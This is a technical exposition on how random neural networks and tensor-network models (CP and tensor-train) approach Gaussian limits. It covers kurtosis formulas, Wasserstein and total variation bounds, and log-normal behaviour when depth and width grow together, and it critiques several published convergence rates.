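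All these arguments assume that different positions in a core have independent weights. *Gaussian Universality and Its Breakdown in Tensor-Network Machine Learning* (2026) treats cores cut from random unitary matrices, whose entries are dependent. The model's outputs are the values of physical observables rather than the tensor's entries. The paper computes higher moments to prove that these outputs converge to a Gaussian process as the bond dimension grows, both for local observables, which involve only part of the chain, and for global ones. If the physical dimension, which corresponds to the number of features $M$ per core, grows instead, local observables still have a Gaussian limit, but global ones remain non-Gaussian.

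## Measuring the distance from the Gaussian limit at finite size

Excess kurtosis only partly measures how far a model of finite width or rank is from its Gaussian limit, so researchers also bound a distance between the two distributions. For networks, the best bounds depend mainly on whether the weights are Gaussian. For tensor models with Gaussian cores, the excess kurtosis at one input has an exact formula, and a theorem about polynomials in Gaussian variables converts it into a bound on the distance.

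### Total variation and Wasserstein distance

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Restricting the events to half-lines gives the Kolmogorov distance. For random vectors, restricting the events to convex sets gives the convex distance.

The Wasserstein-1 distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. It is the smallest value of $E|X-Y|$ over all joint distributions of $X$ and $Y$ in which $X$ has the first distribution and $Y$ has the second. Equivalently, it is the largest difference between $E[h(X)]$ and $E[h(Y)]$ over functions $h$ whose slope is at most 1 in absolute value. The Wasserstein-$p$ distance minimises $(E|X-Y|^p)^{1/p}$ instead, and it increases with $p$.

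The total variation distance to a Gaussian can stay at its maximum of 1 while the Wasserstein-1 distance shrinks to zero. Let $S_n$ be the sum of $n$ coin flips $\pm1$, divided by $\sqrt n$. It takes only $n+1$ values, and a Gaussian variable hits any of them with probability zero, so the total variation distance is 1 at every $n$. But neighbouring values of $S_n$ are only $2/\sqrt n$ apart, and turning its distribution into a Gaussian mostly requires spreading probability into the gaps between them. The Wasserstein-1 distance is therefore about $1/(2\sqrt n)$, or 0.05 for 100 flips.

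### Why Gaussian weights give errors of order $1/n$

Suppose that all weights are Gaussian, and fix one input. Given the earlier layers, the output is Gaussian with a random variance $V$, so it has the distribution of $\sqrt V Z$ for an independent standard Gaussian $Z$. Scale the output so that $E[V]=1$. For a test function $h$, let $g(v) = E[h(\sqrt v Z)]$. Then

$$E[h(\sqrt V Z)] - E[h(Z)] = E[g(V)] - g(1) \approx \tfrac12\, g''(1)\,\mathrm{Var}\,V .$$

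The first-order term vanishes because $V$ has mean 1. In a network of fixed depth whose layers have width $n$, the variance of $V$ falls as $1/n$, and so does the error.

A cruder argument uses the same $Z$ in $\sqrt VZ$ and $Z$, and bounds the distance between their distributions by the average distance between the two variables, $E|\sqrt V-1|\,E|Z|$. This bound is of order $n^{-1/2}$ rather than $n^{-1}$ because it adds the outward movement of probability when $V>1$ to the inward movement when $V<1$, although the two largely cancel in the overall distribution.

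The expansion also gives the size of the error. If the excess kurtosis $\kappa = 3\,\mathrm{Var}\,V$ is small, the density of the output is approximately

$$p_0(x)\left(1 + \frac{\kappa}{24}\,(x^4 - 6x^2 + 3)\right),$$

where $p_0$ is the standard Gaussian density. Integrating the difference gives a total variation distance of about $0.058\,\kappa$ and a Wasserstein-1 distance of about $0.063\,\kappa$. For ReLU networks without biases and with 100 units per layer, $\kappa$ is 0.15 with one hidden layer and 0.31 with two. The total variation distances are therefore about 0.009 and 0.018.

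Favaro, Hanin and colleagues (2023) prove in *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks* that, at a single input, the total variation and Wasserstein-1 distances from the Gaussian limit are both at most a constant times $1/n$, for activation functions that include tanh and ReLU. They also prove a lower bound of the same order for non-constant activation functions, so the rate cannot be improved.

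For several inputs the conditional variance becomes a random covariance matrix. Basteri and Trevisan (2022), in *Quantitative Gaussian Approximation of Randomly Initialized Deep Neural Networks*, bound the Wasserstein-2 distance by a constant times $\sum_l n_l^{-1/2}$. Trevisan (2023), in *Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Weights are Very Close to Gaussian Processes*, improves this to $\sum_l n_l^{-1}$ for every Wasserstein-$p$ distance. Unlike the earlier bound, this one requires the limiting covariance matrix to be invertible at every layer, because the output scales with the square root of the variance. A change of order $1/n$ in a variance changes the standard deviation by order $1/n$ if the variance is positive, but by order $n^{-1/2}$ if it is zero.

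For several inputs, Favaro and colleagues obtain only a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ in the convex distance, and conjecture that $1/n$ is correct. *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks* (2025) settles this when the limiting covariance is invertible. It obtains $1/n$ in the Wasserstein-2 distance and, according to *Wide neural networks with general weights*, in total variation. The convex distance is never larger than total variation, so the $1/n$ bound holds for it too.

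The constants in these bounds can grow quickly with the number of inputs. In the convex bound of Favaro and colleagues, the constant grows no faster than the number of output values compared, raised to the power $65/24$, so doubling that number can multiply the bound by up to about 6.5. They regard the exponent as an artefact of the proof. Their bounds for whole random functions fall only as $n^{-1/8}$.

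### Weights with other distributions

If the weights are not Gaussian, the output is no longer exactly Gaussian conditional on the earlier layers. This adds an error that can be of order $n^{-1/2}$, because the third cumulant of a sum of $n$ scaled terms falls only at that rate.

Take a ReLU network with one hidden layer of $H$ units, Gaussian input weights and no biases. Let each output weight, before the scaling by $H^{-1/2}$, equal $2$ with probability $1/5$ and $-1/2$ with probability $4/5$. These weights have mean 0 and variance 1, like standard Gaussians, but their third moment is 1.5. The output's skewness (its third moment divided by its cubed standard deviation) is about $3.4/\sqrt H$. For a small skewness $s$, the total variation distance from the Gaussian limit is about $0.13\,|s|$. At $H=100$ this is 0.04, nearly five times the distance for Gaussian output weights. Halving the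 distance takes four times as many units with these weights, but only twice as many with Gaussian ones.

Symmetric weights have no skewness, but they can still produce an error of order $n^{-1/2}$ if the output is discrete. With coin-flip output weights and hidden units that output $\pm1$, a network of 100 units outputs exactly zero with probability 0.08. The output's distribution function therefore jumps by 0.08 at zero, while a Gaussian's is continuous, so the Kolmogorov distance is at least 0.04. A Gaussian output bias smooths the jumps but does not remove any skewness caused by asymmetric weights. For a theorem that covers all weight distributions with enough moments, $n^{-1/2}$ is therefore the best possible rate.

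Early bounds for non-Gaussian weights, such as Klukowski's in 2022, covered networks with one hidden layer, under what Ross calls fairly restrictive assumptions. Balasubramanian and Ross cover deep networks without any condition on the limiting covariance. With $L$ hidden layers of width $n$ and weights with finite moments of every order, their bound on the Wasserstein-1 distance falls nearly as fast as $n^{-1/6^L}$. For two hidden layers the exponent is $1/36$, so halving the bound requires a network about 70 billion times wider. The exponent is this small mostly because of the proof method. At each layer, they first bound a weaker distance that uses only smooth test functions, and converting that bound to Wasserstein-1 divides the exponent by three.

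*Wide neural networks with general weights* proves a bound of order $n^{-1/2}$ with a different version of Stein's method, a technique that measures how far a variable is from satisfying an identity that characterises the Gaussian. For a single input, the bound holds in the Kolmogorov and Wasserstein-1 distances. It assumes Gaussian biases with positive variance and weights with finite moments up to order $5\cdot 2^{L+1}$, which is 80 for three hidden layers. The bound is explicit but far too large to give a usable width. Even for one hidden layer, it contains a factor of 7.3 million and several other large factors.

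*Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito, 2026) requires only that the weights have finite third moments. The proof replaces the weights with Gaussian ones layer by layer, extending the exchange technique that Hanin used for the last layer. Applying that technique directly to deeper layers fails because it treats the next layer as a vector of $n$ coordinates, and the error estimate grows as $n^3$. Giovagnini and colleagues start from the output, so the layers after the current one already have Gaussian weights. Averaging over those weights makes the output depend only weakly on any single unit, which offsets the factor $n^3$.

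With Gaussian biases, their bound in total variation and Wasserstein-1 distance is of order $n^{-1/2}$. Their introduction gives a rate of about $n^{-1/4}$ for the Wasserstein-2 distance, but the bound in their theorems contains the term $(\sum_k n_k^{-1/2})^{1/4}$, which is of order $n^{-1/8}$ when two or more hidden layers have equal width.

The table compares these results for networks of fixed depth with hidden layers of width $n$. A Lipschitz activation function has a bounded slope.

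| Result | Weights | Activation function | Distance | Rate | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basteri and Trevisan | Gaussian | Lipschitz | Wasserstein-2, several inputs | $n^{-1/2}$ | none on the covariance |
| Favaro and colleagues | Gaussian | polynomially bounded derivative | total variation and Wasserstein-1, one input | $n^{-1}$ | positive limiting variance |
| Trevisan | Gaussian | Lipschitz | Wasserstein-$p$, several inputs | $n^{-1}$ | invertible covariances |
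| Balasubramanian and Ross | general | Lipschitz | Wasserstein-1, several inputs | nearly $n^{-1/6^L}$ | none on the covariance |
| *Wide neural networks with general weights* | general | Lipschitz | Kolmogorov and Wasserstein-1, one input | $n^{-1/2}$ | Gaussian biases, many moments |
| Giovagnini and colleagues | general after the first layer | bounded, with three bounded derivatives | total variation and Wasserstein-1, one input | $n^{-1/2}$ | Gaussian biases and first layer |

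### Exact kurtosis of CP and tensor-train models

For tensor models with Gaussian cores, the excess kurtosis at one input follows from the structure of the sum. Scale the features so that the output has variance 1. Each term of a CP model is then, up to the factor $R^{-1/2}$, a product of $D$ independent standard Gaussians. The product has fourth moment $3^D$, and averaging over $R$ independent terms divides its excess kurtosis by $R$:

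$$\kappa_{\text{CP}} = \frac{3^D - 3}{R}.$$

For a tensor train, the output's variance given all cores but the last is, as before, a product of $D-1$ independent factors with mean 1 and variance $2/R_d$. Each factor has second moment $1+2/R_d$, so

$$\kappa_{\text{TT}} = 3\left[\prod_{d=1}^{D-1}\left(1+\frac{2}{R_d}\right) - 1\right],$$

which is $3[(1+2/R)^{D-1}-1]$ when all ranks equal $R$. At $D=2$ both formulas give $6/R$, as they must, because the models are the same.

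| Number of cores $D$ | CP | Tensor train, for large $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $6/R$ | $6/R$ |
| 4 | $78/R$ | $18/R$ |
| 8 | $6{,}558/R$ | $42/R$ |
| 16 | $43{,}046{,}718/R$ | $90/R$ |

A CP model multiplies $D$ Gaussians together before averaging, and the product has very heavy tails. A tensor train averages over $R$ values after each multiplication, which limits how heavy the tails become.

### From kurtosis to distance

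For the outputs of these tensor models, a small excess kurtosis proves that the distribution is nearly Gaussian, which it does not usually do for other random variables. This is because the outputs belong to the $D$-th Wiener chaos, since each product in an output takes one weight from each core and the cores are independent Gaussians. The $D$-th Wiener chaos consists, roughly, of polynomials of degree $D$ in independent Gaussians that are uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree.

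Nualart and Peccati proved the fourth-moment theorem for this class in 2005. For a fixed $D\ge2$, a sequence of variables in the $D$-th chaos with variance 1 converges to a standard Gaussian if and only if its excess kurtosis goes to zero. Nourdin and Peccati later added a bound on the total variation distance to the Gaussian:

$$d_{\text{TV}} \le 2\sqrt{\frac{D-1}{3D}\,\kappa}\; .$$

Since $\kappa$ is of order $1/R$, this bound is of order $R^{-1/2}$. In 2015 they sharpened it by showing that, when such a sequence converges, its total variation distance from the Gaussian limit lies between two constant multiples of the larger of $\kappa$ and the absolute value of the third moment. Here the third moment is zero, because flipping the sign of every weight in one core flips the sign of the output without changing its distribution. For a fixed number of cores, the distance is therefore exactly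 of order $1/R$, for CP models and for tensor trains with equal ranks.

The two versions differ greatly in practice. For a CP model with $D=4$ and $R=250$, $\kappa$ is 0.31 and the explicit bound is 0.56. The output is also conditionally Gaussian, so the earlier estimate $0.058\,\kappa$ applies and gives a distance of about 0.02.

The theorem requires Gaussian weights. If the entries of the cores are coin flips instead, the output is discrete, so its total variation distance from a Gaussian is 1 at every rank, just as it is for a sum of coin flips.

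### The same moments in random projections

A random projection maps a large vector or tensor to $k$ numbers while approximately preserving its length. In *Tensorized Random Projections*, Rakhshan and Rabusseau (2020) save memory by taking inner products with $k$ independent random tensors in CP or tensor-train form and dividing by $\sqrt k$. When the input is a product of feature vectors, each inner product, before this division, is the output $f(x)$ of a random CP or tensor-train model. The error in the squared length therefore depends on the fourth moment of $f(x)$, as does the excess kurtosis.

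For an input tensor of length 1, Rakhshan and Rabusseau prove these bounds on the variance of the squared length after projection:

$$\text{TT: } \frac1k\left[3\left(1+\frac2R\right)^{D-1}-1\right], \qquad \text{CP: } \frac1k\left[3^{D-1}\left(1+\frac2R\right)-1\right].$$

A projection with independent Gaussian entries has variance $2/k$. As the rank grows, the tensor-train bound falls to this value, but the CP bound never falls below $(3^{D-1}-1)/k$. Rakhshan and Rabusseau conclude that the CP format is unsuitable for tensors with many indices.

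The CP bound is too pessimistic at high rank. At $R=1$ it shows that one term has fourth moment at most $3^D$. The terms are independent, so averaging $R$ of them gives a variance of at most

$$\frac1k\left[2 + \frac{3^D-3}{R}\right],$$

which does fall to $2/k$. For $D=8$ and $R=100$, the factor in brackets is 67.6, compared with 2,230 in the published bound and 2.4 for a tensor train. The tensor train is still far better at this rank, but a CP projection also approaches a Gaussian one if its rank grows well beyond $3^D$.

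The tensor-train bound holds for every input tensor, and rank-one tensors attain it. Any linear combination $\sum_i\alpha_i f(x_i)$ is the inner product of the random weight tensor with a fixed tensor, so its excess kurtosis is at most the one-input value. With equal ranks and Gaussian cores, the fourth-moment theorem and the Cramér–Wold device therefore give a second proof of the joint Gaussian limit for tensor trains. Networks can behave differently, as in the earlier example with step units.

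With two cores the dependence on the input is explicit. If the input is a matrix $X$ with squared entries adding up to 1, Rakhshan and Rabusseau's exact variance corresponds to an excess kurtosis of

$$\frac6R\,\mathrm{tr}\left[(X^\top X)^2\right].$$

The trace is 1 for a rank-one matrix and $1/s$ for a matrix with $s$ equal singular values. So the entry $W_{11}$ of a random matrix of rank $R$ has excess kurtosis $6/R$, while the sum $W_{11}+W_{22}$ has excess kurtosis $3/R$.

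*Linear-Scaling Tensor Train Sketching* stacks many independent blocks of tensor-train projections and requires that, with high probability, the combined projection not shrink any vector in a given $r$-dimensional subspace too much. This is a stronger requirement than small variance at one input. A rank $R$ of order $D$ suffices, with a number of blocks that grows almost linearly with $r$ and does not depend on $D$. Earlier guarantees required a number of projections that grew exponentially with $D$. The kurtosis formula suggests why rank of order $D$ is the right scale, because $(1+2/R)^{D-1}$ is less than $e^{2(D-1)/R}$, which stays bounded at that rank.

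Such a projection need not be nearly Gaussian. At $R = 2(D-1)$, the excess kurtosis approaches $3(e-1)\approx 5.2$ as $D$ grows. A Gaussian limit requires the excess kurtosis to vanish, but preserving lengths only requires the fourth moment to stay bounded. In the paper's experiments, the projections worked better on subspaces spanned by rank-4 tensor trains than on those spanned by rank-one tensors, which is consistent with rank-one inputs being the worst case.

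Other weight distributions can reduce the fourth moment. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2020) study tensor-train projections with all ranks equal to 1 and find that coin-flip weights are an optimal choice. With ten features of equal size, each coin-flip core multiplies the fourth moment by 2.8 instead of 3. At $D=8$, this lowers the excess kurtosis of a CP model from $6{,}558/R$ to about $3{,}775/R$.

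### The published rates for equal numbers of parameters

Wesel and Batselier compare CP models and tensor trains with the same number of parameters $P$. With $M$ features per core and equal ranks, the counts are

$$P_{\text{CP}} = MDR, \qquad P_{\text{TT}} = 2MR + M(D-2)R^2 .$$

For the CP model, they take the usual central-limit rate $R^{-1/2}$, which becomes $(MD/P)^{1/2}$. For the tensor train, they apply the same rate to all $R^{D-1}$ paths and approximate the parameter count by $MDR^2$. This gives

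$$\left(R^{D-1}\right)^{-1/2} \approx \left(\frac{MD}{P}\right)^{(D-1)/4}.$$

They conclude that the tensor train converges faster and that its advantage increases with $D$.

The tensor-train rate assumes that the paths are independent, but they are not. With Gaussian cores, the true distance is of order $1/R$ for any fixed $D\ge2$, which is of order $P^{-1/2}$ for $D\ge3$. The published exponent $(D-1)/4$ is correct at $D=3$ but too large for $D\ge4$. At $D=16$, it gives $P^{-15/4}$ instead of $P^{-1/2}$.

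The published rate for the CP model is too slow when the cores are Gaussian, since the distance is of order $1/R$ and hence $1/P$. For fixed $D\ge3$ and enough parameters, this reverses the published ranking, because the rank grows in proportion to $P$ in a CP model but only to $\sqrt P$ in a tensor train. But the CP constant grows as $3^D$, so the CP model can need a very large number of parameters before it becomes closer to Gaussian than the tensor train. For $M=10$, the two models have equal excess kurtosis at about 600 parameters for $D=4$, 2.5 million for $D=8$ and $4\times10^{13}$ for $D=16$.

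### The sampling experiment

To test their rates, Wesel and Batselier drew 10,000 random models of each kind, with $M=10$ and up to 10,000 parameters, for $D=2$, 4, 8 and 16. The preprint specifies Gaussian cores. They compared the outputs with the limiting Gaussian at ten random inputs, one input at a time, using the Cramér–von Mises statistic

$$W^2 = N\int \left(F_N(x) - F(x)\right)^2 dF(x).$$

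Here $F_N(x)$ is the fraction of the $N$ sampled outputs that are at most $x$, and $F$ is the Gaussian distribution function.

The tensor train was closer to the Gaussian at $D=8$ and $D=16$, and the two models coincide at $D=2$. At $D=4$ the CP model was closer, contrary to the published rates. The kurtosis formulas predict all of these results. The table gives the formulas' values at 10,000 parameters, with fractional ranks so that both models have exactly that many parameters.

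| $D$ | CP rank | CP excess kurtosis | TT rank | TT excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 0.012 | 500 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 250 | 0.31 | 21.9 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 125 | 52 | 12.7 | 5.3 |
| 16 | 62.5 | 689,000 | 8.4 | 71 |

The discrepancy at $D=4$ comes from the assumption of independent paths, not from the approximation $P\approx MDR^2$, to which Wesel and Batselier attribute it. Correcting the approximation makes the discrepancy worse. At 10,000 parameters, the approximation gives a tensor-train rank of 15.8, whereas the exact count allows 21.9. At the exact rank, their rate $R^{-3/2}$ predicts an error of 0.010 for the tensor train instead of 0.016, compared with 0.063 for the CP model.

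By the kurtosis formulas, only the CP model needs exponentially more parameters as $D$ increases, contrary to the paper's claim that both models do. To bring the excess kurtosis down to 1 with $M=10$, a CP model needs 3,120 parameters at $D=4$, 525,000 at $D=8$ and 6.9 billion at $D=16$. A tensor train needs about 8,300, 137,000 and 1.5 million at the same values of $D$, which is roughly cubic growth for large $D$.

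Sampling noise limits what the experiment can detect. Even if the model were exactly Gaussian, $W^2$ would average $1/6$. By the density expansion, a small excess kurtosis $\kappa$ adds about $2.5\,\kappa^2$ when $N=10{,}000$. At $D=4$ and 10,000 parameters, this predicts $W^2$ of roughly 0.4 for the CP model and 2 for the tensor train, which are easy to tell apart. The kurtosis contribution equals the noise average of $1/6$ at $\kappa\approx0.26$, so 10,000 samples are of little use for distinguishing models with much smaller excess kurtosis from a Gaussian.

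### When the kurtosis is large

Excess kurtosis measures the distance from the Gaussian well in these models only when it is small, because the fourth moment can come almost entirely from events too rare to affect the rest of the distribution. Suppose a variable is Gaussian with variance 0.9, except that with probability 1 in 10,000 its variance is 1,000. Its total variance is close to 1 and its excess kurtosis is about 300, yet its total variation distance from a standard Gaussian is only 0.025. A Laplace variable of variance 1 is farther away, at a distance of 0.14, although its excess kurtosis is only 3.

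The same caution applies to the values at $D=16$. The CP model's excess kurtosis is almost 10,000 times the tensor train's, but their $W^2$ values cannot differ by anything close to that factor. With 10,000 samples, a model that always output zero would have a $W^2$ of about 833, and Wesel and Batselier's values at $D=16$ are in the hundreds. Both models are far from Gaussian there. The tensor train's conditional variance has mean 1 but a median of about 0.16, so most draws of the weights give outputs much smaller than the limiting process would, and a few give much larger ones.

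Estimating the kurtosis from samples does not help, because in a sample of $N$ values the average fourth power divided by the squared average square cannot exceed $N$. For example, 10,000 draws cannot give an estimate of 689,000. When the formula gives an excess kurtosis well above 1, comparing models also requires simulating the whole distribution and measuring its distance from the Gaussian, for example with $W^2$ or the Kolmogorov distance.

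## Checking the limit when depth or the number of factors grows

The excess kurtosis of a tensor train depends on its number of cores $D$ and its rank $R$ through $(1+2/R)^{D-1}$. Raising the rank brings the output closer to a Gaussian, and adding cores takes it further away. When both grow, the limit depends on the ratio $D/R$, just as it depends on the ratio of depth to width in neural networks.

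### A tensor train as a deep linear network

Take a single input and Gaussian cores, scaled so that the output has variance 1. The output is then

$$f = \frac{1}{\sqrt{R_1\cdots R_{D-1}}}\;G^{(1)}G^{(2)}\cdots G^{(D)},$$

where the $G^{(d)}$ are independent matrices of standard Gaussians. As the earlier comparison with networks showed, a deep linear network (one with the identity as its activation function) has the same output distribution at one input if its hidden layers have widths $R_1,\dots,R_{D-1}$.

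As in the earlier proof for Gaussian cores, each core except the last multiplies the output's conditional variance by an independent factor, the average of the squares of $R_d$ standard Gaussians. The sum of these squares is a chi-squared variable $\chi^2_{R_d}$, so

$$f = \sqrt V\,Z, \qquad V = \prod_{d=1}^{D-1}\frac{\chi^2_{R_d}}{R_d},$$

with independent factors and an independent standard Gaussian $Z$. Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, write the squared length of a Gaussian matrix product in the same way. For deep linear networks with several outputs, *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks with multiple outputs* (2024) finds a similar mixture of Gaussians, with Wishart matrices, the matrix version of chi-squared variables, in place of these factors.

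### A central limit theorem for the logarithm

The logarithm of $V$ is a sum of independent terms, so a second central limit theorem applies to it. Suppose all ranks equal $R$. Each factor is $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ has mean 0 and variance $2/R$. Since $\log(1+\varepsilon)\approx\varepsilon-\varepsilon^2/2$, each term has mean about $-1/R$ and variance about $2/R$. If $D$ and $R$ grow with $D/R\to t$, then

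$$\log V \longrightarrow N(-t,\,2t).$$

In the limit, $V$ is log-normal (its logarithm is Gaussian), and the output is a standard Gaussian multiplied by an independent scale $\sqrt V$. The output's variance is still 1, but $E[V^2]=e^{2t}$, so the ratio $E[f^4]/E[f^2]^2$ is $3e^{2t}$ instead of the Gaussian value of 3.

| How the sizes grow | Random variance $V$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $D$ fixed, $R\to\infty$ | tends to 1 | Gaussian |
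| $D/R\to t>0$ | becomes log-normal | Gaussian times a log-normal scale |
| $R$ fixed, $D\to\infty$ | tends to 0 | tends to 0 in probability, with variance 1 at every $D$ |

The Gaussian limit also holds as the number of cores $D$ grows, provided $D/R\to0$, because the variance of $V$, $(1+2/R)^{D-1}-1$, then tends to zero. With unequal ranks, $\sum_d 1/R_d$ replaces $D/R$. In that case, a log-normal limit requires every rank to grow, because a rank fixed at 5, for example, contributes a chi-squared factor that does not average out.

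The next table shows how quickly the departure from a Gaussian becomes large.

| $D/R$ | Fourth-moment ratio | Median of $V$ | Probability that $V<0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.90 | below 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 8.2 | 0.61 | 4% |
| 1 | 22 | 0.37 | 18% |
| 2 | 164 | 0.14 | 44% |

In *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2021) derive exact densities for linear and ReLU networks of finite width, and show that the moments converge to those of a Gaussian with a log-normal scale as depth and width grow. Moments alone do not establish this limit, because other distributions have the same moments as a log-normal, but the argument through $\log V$ avoids this problem.

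Tensor trains and deep linear networks behave differently when evaluated at several inputs. In a tensor train, two inputs that differ only in the last variable have the same $V$, because $V$ involves only the earlier cores. If the inputs differ in every variable, and each core's kernel gives them a correlation below some constant less than 1, the two rows of partial products soon become almost orthogonal, and the two values of $V$ become independent in the limit. In a deep linear network, the two values stay dependent because every layer applies the same matrix to both inputs.

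### Adding cores at a fixed rank

If the rank stays fixed, each core adds a negative amount to $\log V$ on average, because the average of a logarithm is less than the logarithm of the average. By the law of large numbers, $\log V$ falls in proportion to the number of cores. Hanin and Nica distinguish the same three ways of taking the limit, although for bounded widths their text gives the limit of the logarithm as $+\infty$ instead of $-\infty$.

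At rank 8, each core lowers $\log V$ by 0.13 on average, so with 101 cores the median of $V$ is about $2\times10^{-6}$ and a typical output is of order 0.001. The variance is still 1 because very rare draws give very large outputs. The fourth-moment ratio is about $1.5\times10^{10}$.

This contradicts Guo and Draper's theorem of a Gaussian limit as the number of cores grows. Their covariance formula gives a variance of 1 with the scaling used here, whereas a function that is always zero, though technically a Gaussian process, has a variance of 0. More cores do give more paths, but Guo and Draper treat these paths as independent in their proof.

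The calculation so far is for an open chain, but their model is a closed ring, whose output is the trace of a product of $D$ square matrices. A similar argument works here. Each scaled Gaussian matrix multiplies the squared length of a fixed vector by an independent factor $\chi^2_R/R$, so the squared length of each column of the product is a product of $D$ such factors, which tends to zero as $D$ grows. A diagonal entry cannot exceed the length of its column, so the trace also tends to zero, although its variance is 1 at every $D$.

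The ring's fourth moment also has an exact formula. Averaging over a Gaussian core pairs up four copies of the product in one of three ways. Neighbouring cores contribute $R^2$ if their pairings agree and $R$ if they differ. These weights form a $3\times3$ matrix with eigenvalues $R^2+2R$, $R^2-R$ and $R^2-R$. Going once around the ring gives the trace of its $D$-th power, and dividing by the squared second moment $R^{2D}$ gives

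$$\frac{E[f^4]}{E[f^2]^2} = \left(1+\frac2R\right)^D + 2\left(1-\frac1R\right)^D .$$

For a fixed number of cores, this ratio approaches 3 as $R$ grows, with an error of order $1/R^2$, compared with $1/R$ for the chain. The error is smaller because one of the random cuts described earlier is enough to split a chain, while splitting a ring takes two. If $R$ stays fixed and $D$ grows, the ratio still diverges.

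Guo and Draper plot four random functions from a model with five cores and rank 8. With Gaussian cores, an open chain of this size has a fourth-moment ratio of $3\times1.25^4\approx7.3$, and a ring has about 4.1. Four functions are too few to show either departure from a Gaussian. The open-chain value is relevant because their covariance formula counts $R^{D-1}$ paths, as for a chain, while a ring has $R^D$.

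The output of a CP model becomes Gaussian as the number of factors $D$ grows only if the rank $R$ grows exponentially with $D$. With Gaussian cores, each term is a product of $D$ Gaussians, and most of its variance comes from draws whose square is roughly $2.07^D$. The Lindeberg condition therefore holds if $R$ grows at a faster exponential rate than $2.07^D$. If $R$ grows at a slower rate, the output tends to zero in probability. The excess kurtosis vanishes only if $R$ grows faster than $3^D$, so at rates between $2.07^D$ and $3^D$, the output becomes Gaussian even though its excess kurtosis diverges.

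### Depth and width in nonlinear networks

ReLU networks behave similarly at a single input. With the usual scaling and no biases, the factor for each hidden layer of width $n$ has variance $5/n$ instead of $2/n$. After $L$ layers, the logarithm of the variance is approximately $N(-\beta/2,\beta)$ with $\beta=5L/n$. A ReLU network with 20 layers of 100 units has $\beta=1$, the same as a tensor train whose number of cores is half its rank.

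Hanin and Nica prove this for weights with any symmetric distribution that has finite moments and gives no single value positive probability. They represent each ReLU layer by a random matrix whose rows are each set to zero with probability $1/2$. The fourth moment of the weights affects only the first layer's contribution to $\beta$, which is of order $1/n$, so the log-normal limit is the same for all these distributions when depth and width grow in proportion. Their bound on the Kolmogorov distance between the logarithm and its Gaussian approximation is then of order $n^{-1/5}$. They apply the result to gradients at the start of training, which can become very large or very small when $L/n$ is large.

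If the width stays fixed, a ReLU network's output can also become exactly zero because every unit in some layer switches off. Noci and colleagues give the probability of this event, which is $1-(1-2^{-n})^L$ when all $L$ layers have width $n$. With five units per layer and 100 layers, it is 96 per cent.

Residual networks add each layer's input to its output. In *The Future is Log-Gaussian*, Li, Nica and Roy (2021) study ReLU layers that compute $\alpha$ times the input plus $\lambda$ times an ordinary layer. For $\alpha=\lambda=1/\sqrt2$, the main contribution to $\beta$ is $2.25\,L/n$, less than half its value without the added input. The mean and variance of the logarithm also change because slightly fewer than half of the units are active and the numbers of active units in different layers are correlated. Their theorem relies on a conjecture about these two effects, and simulations support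 the conjecture. Giving each unit's activation function a random sign removes both effects and the need for the conjecture. In their simulations with 100 units per layer, the Gaussian prediction was already visibly wrong at $L/n=0.1$.

### Several inputs in a deep network

In ordinary ReLU networks, the correlation between different inputs approaches 1 with depth, so a very deep network gives almost the same random output for all inputs of equal length. Li, Nica and Roy (2022), in *The Neural Covariance SDE*, simulated networks with 150 layers of 150 units and found that the correlation approached 1 faster than the infinite-width recursion predicts. Random fluctuations can push the correlation close to 1, where further fluctuations are too small to bring it back.

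One way to obtain a useful joint limit in depth and width is to make the activation function more nearly linear as the width $n$ grows. For a ReLU-like function, the slopes on the two sides of zero differ from 1 by order $1/\sqrt n$. Each layer then changes the covariance matrix only slightly, and its evolution through the layers converges to the solution of a stochastic differential equation. The final covariance matrix is still random, so the network's output is a mixture of Gaussians. The limit is that of a deep linear network if the activation function becomes linear too quickly, and it is degenerate if the function does so too slowly.

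Hanin and Jiang (2026), in *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs*, use this equation to study Bayesian inference from $P$ data points. They find that the relevant ratio is $LP/n$ for the posterior, but $L/n$ for the prior at a fixed set of inputs. A small $L/n$ therefore doesn't justify the Gaussian approximation on a large data set. Their proof first sends depth and width to infinity and then lets $P$ grow, and they do not prove that the order of these limits doesn't matter. Outside such special cases, *Wide neural networks with general weights* calls the joint limit of depth and width "largely open".

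For moderate depth, a correction to the Gaussian may be enough. Nica and Ortmann (2026), in *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*, multiply the Gaussian density by a polynomial that matches the fourth cumulants. At one input this is the density expansion used earlier, but their version also covers several inputs and units. At fixed depth, if the limiting covariance matrices are invertible, the correction reduces the total variation error from order $1/n$ to $1/n^2$. In tests on ReLU networks of width 100, with about 17 million samples per layer, it was more accurate than the Gaussian at layers 2, 4 and 8.

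The correction fails once the excess kurtosis exceeds 4, because the corrected density is then negative near $x=\pm\sqrt3$. For ReLU layers of width 100, this happens at 18 layers. At greater depths, the log-normal description is better.

Depth does not have to cause a departure from the Gaussian limit. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) studies layers of the form

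$$Y_l = Y_{l-1} + L^{-1/2}\,W_lY_{l-1},$$

where the entries of $W_l$ have variance $1/n$. The relative change in squared length at each layer has a variance of about $4/(nL)$, so the total over $L$ layers is about $4/n$, whatever the depth. The fluctuations disappear as the width grows, and the two limits can be taken in either order. In a plain network, each layer contributes a variance of order $1/n$ that does not shrink as layers are added.

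### Random matrix product states

Physicists have found the same log-normal factor in random quantum states. A state of a chain of $N$ sites, each with $d$ levels, has $d^N$ complex amplitudes, whose squared magnitudes are the probabilities of the measurement outcomes. A matrix product state stores these amplitudes as a tensor train with bond dimension $\chi$. Garnerone, de Oliveira and Zanardi (2009), in *Typicality in random matrix product states*, build such states from random unitary matrices. They prove that if $\chi$ grows faster than $N^2$, measurements on a small part of the chain have nearly the same average result in almost every state. Their simulations suggest linear growth may be enough.

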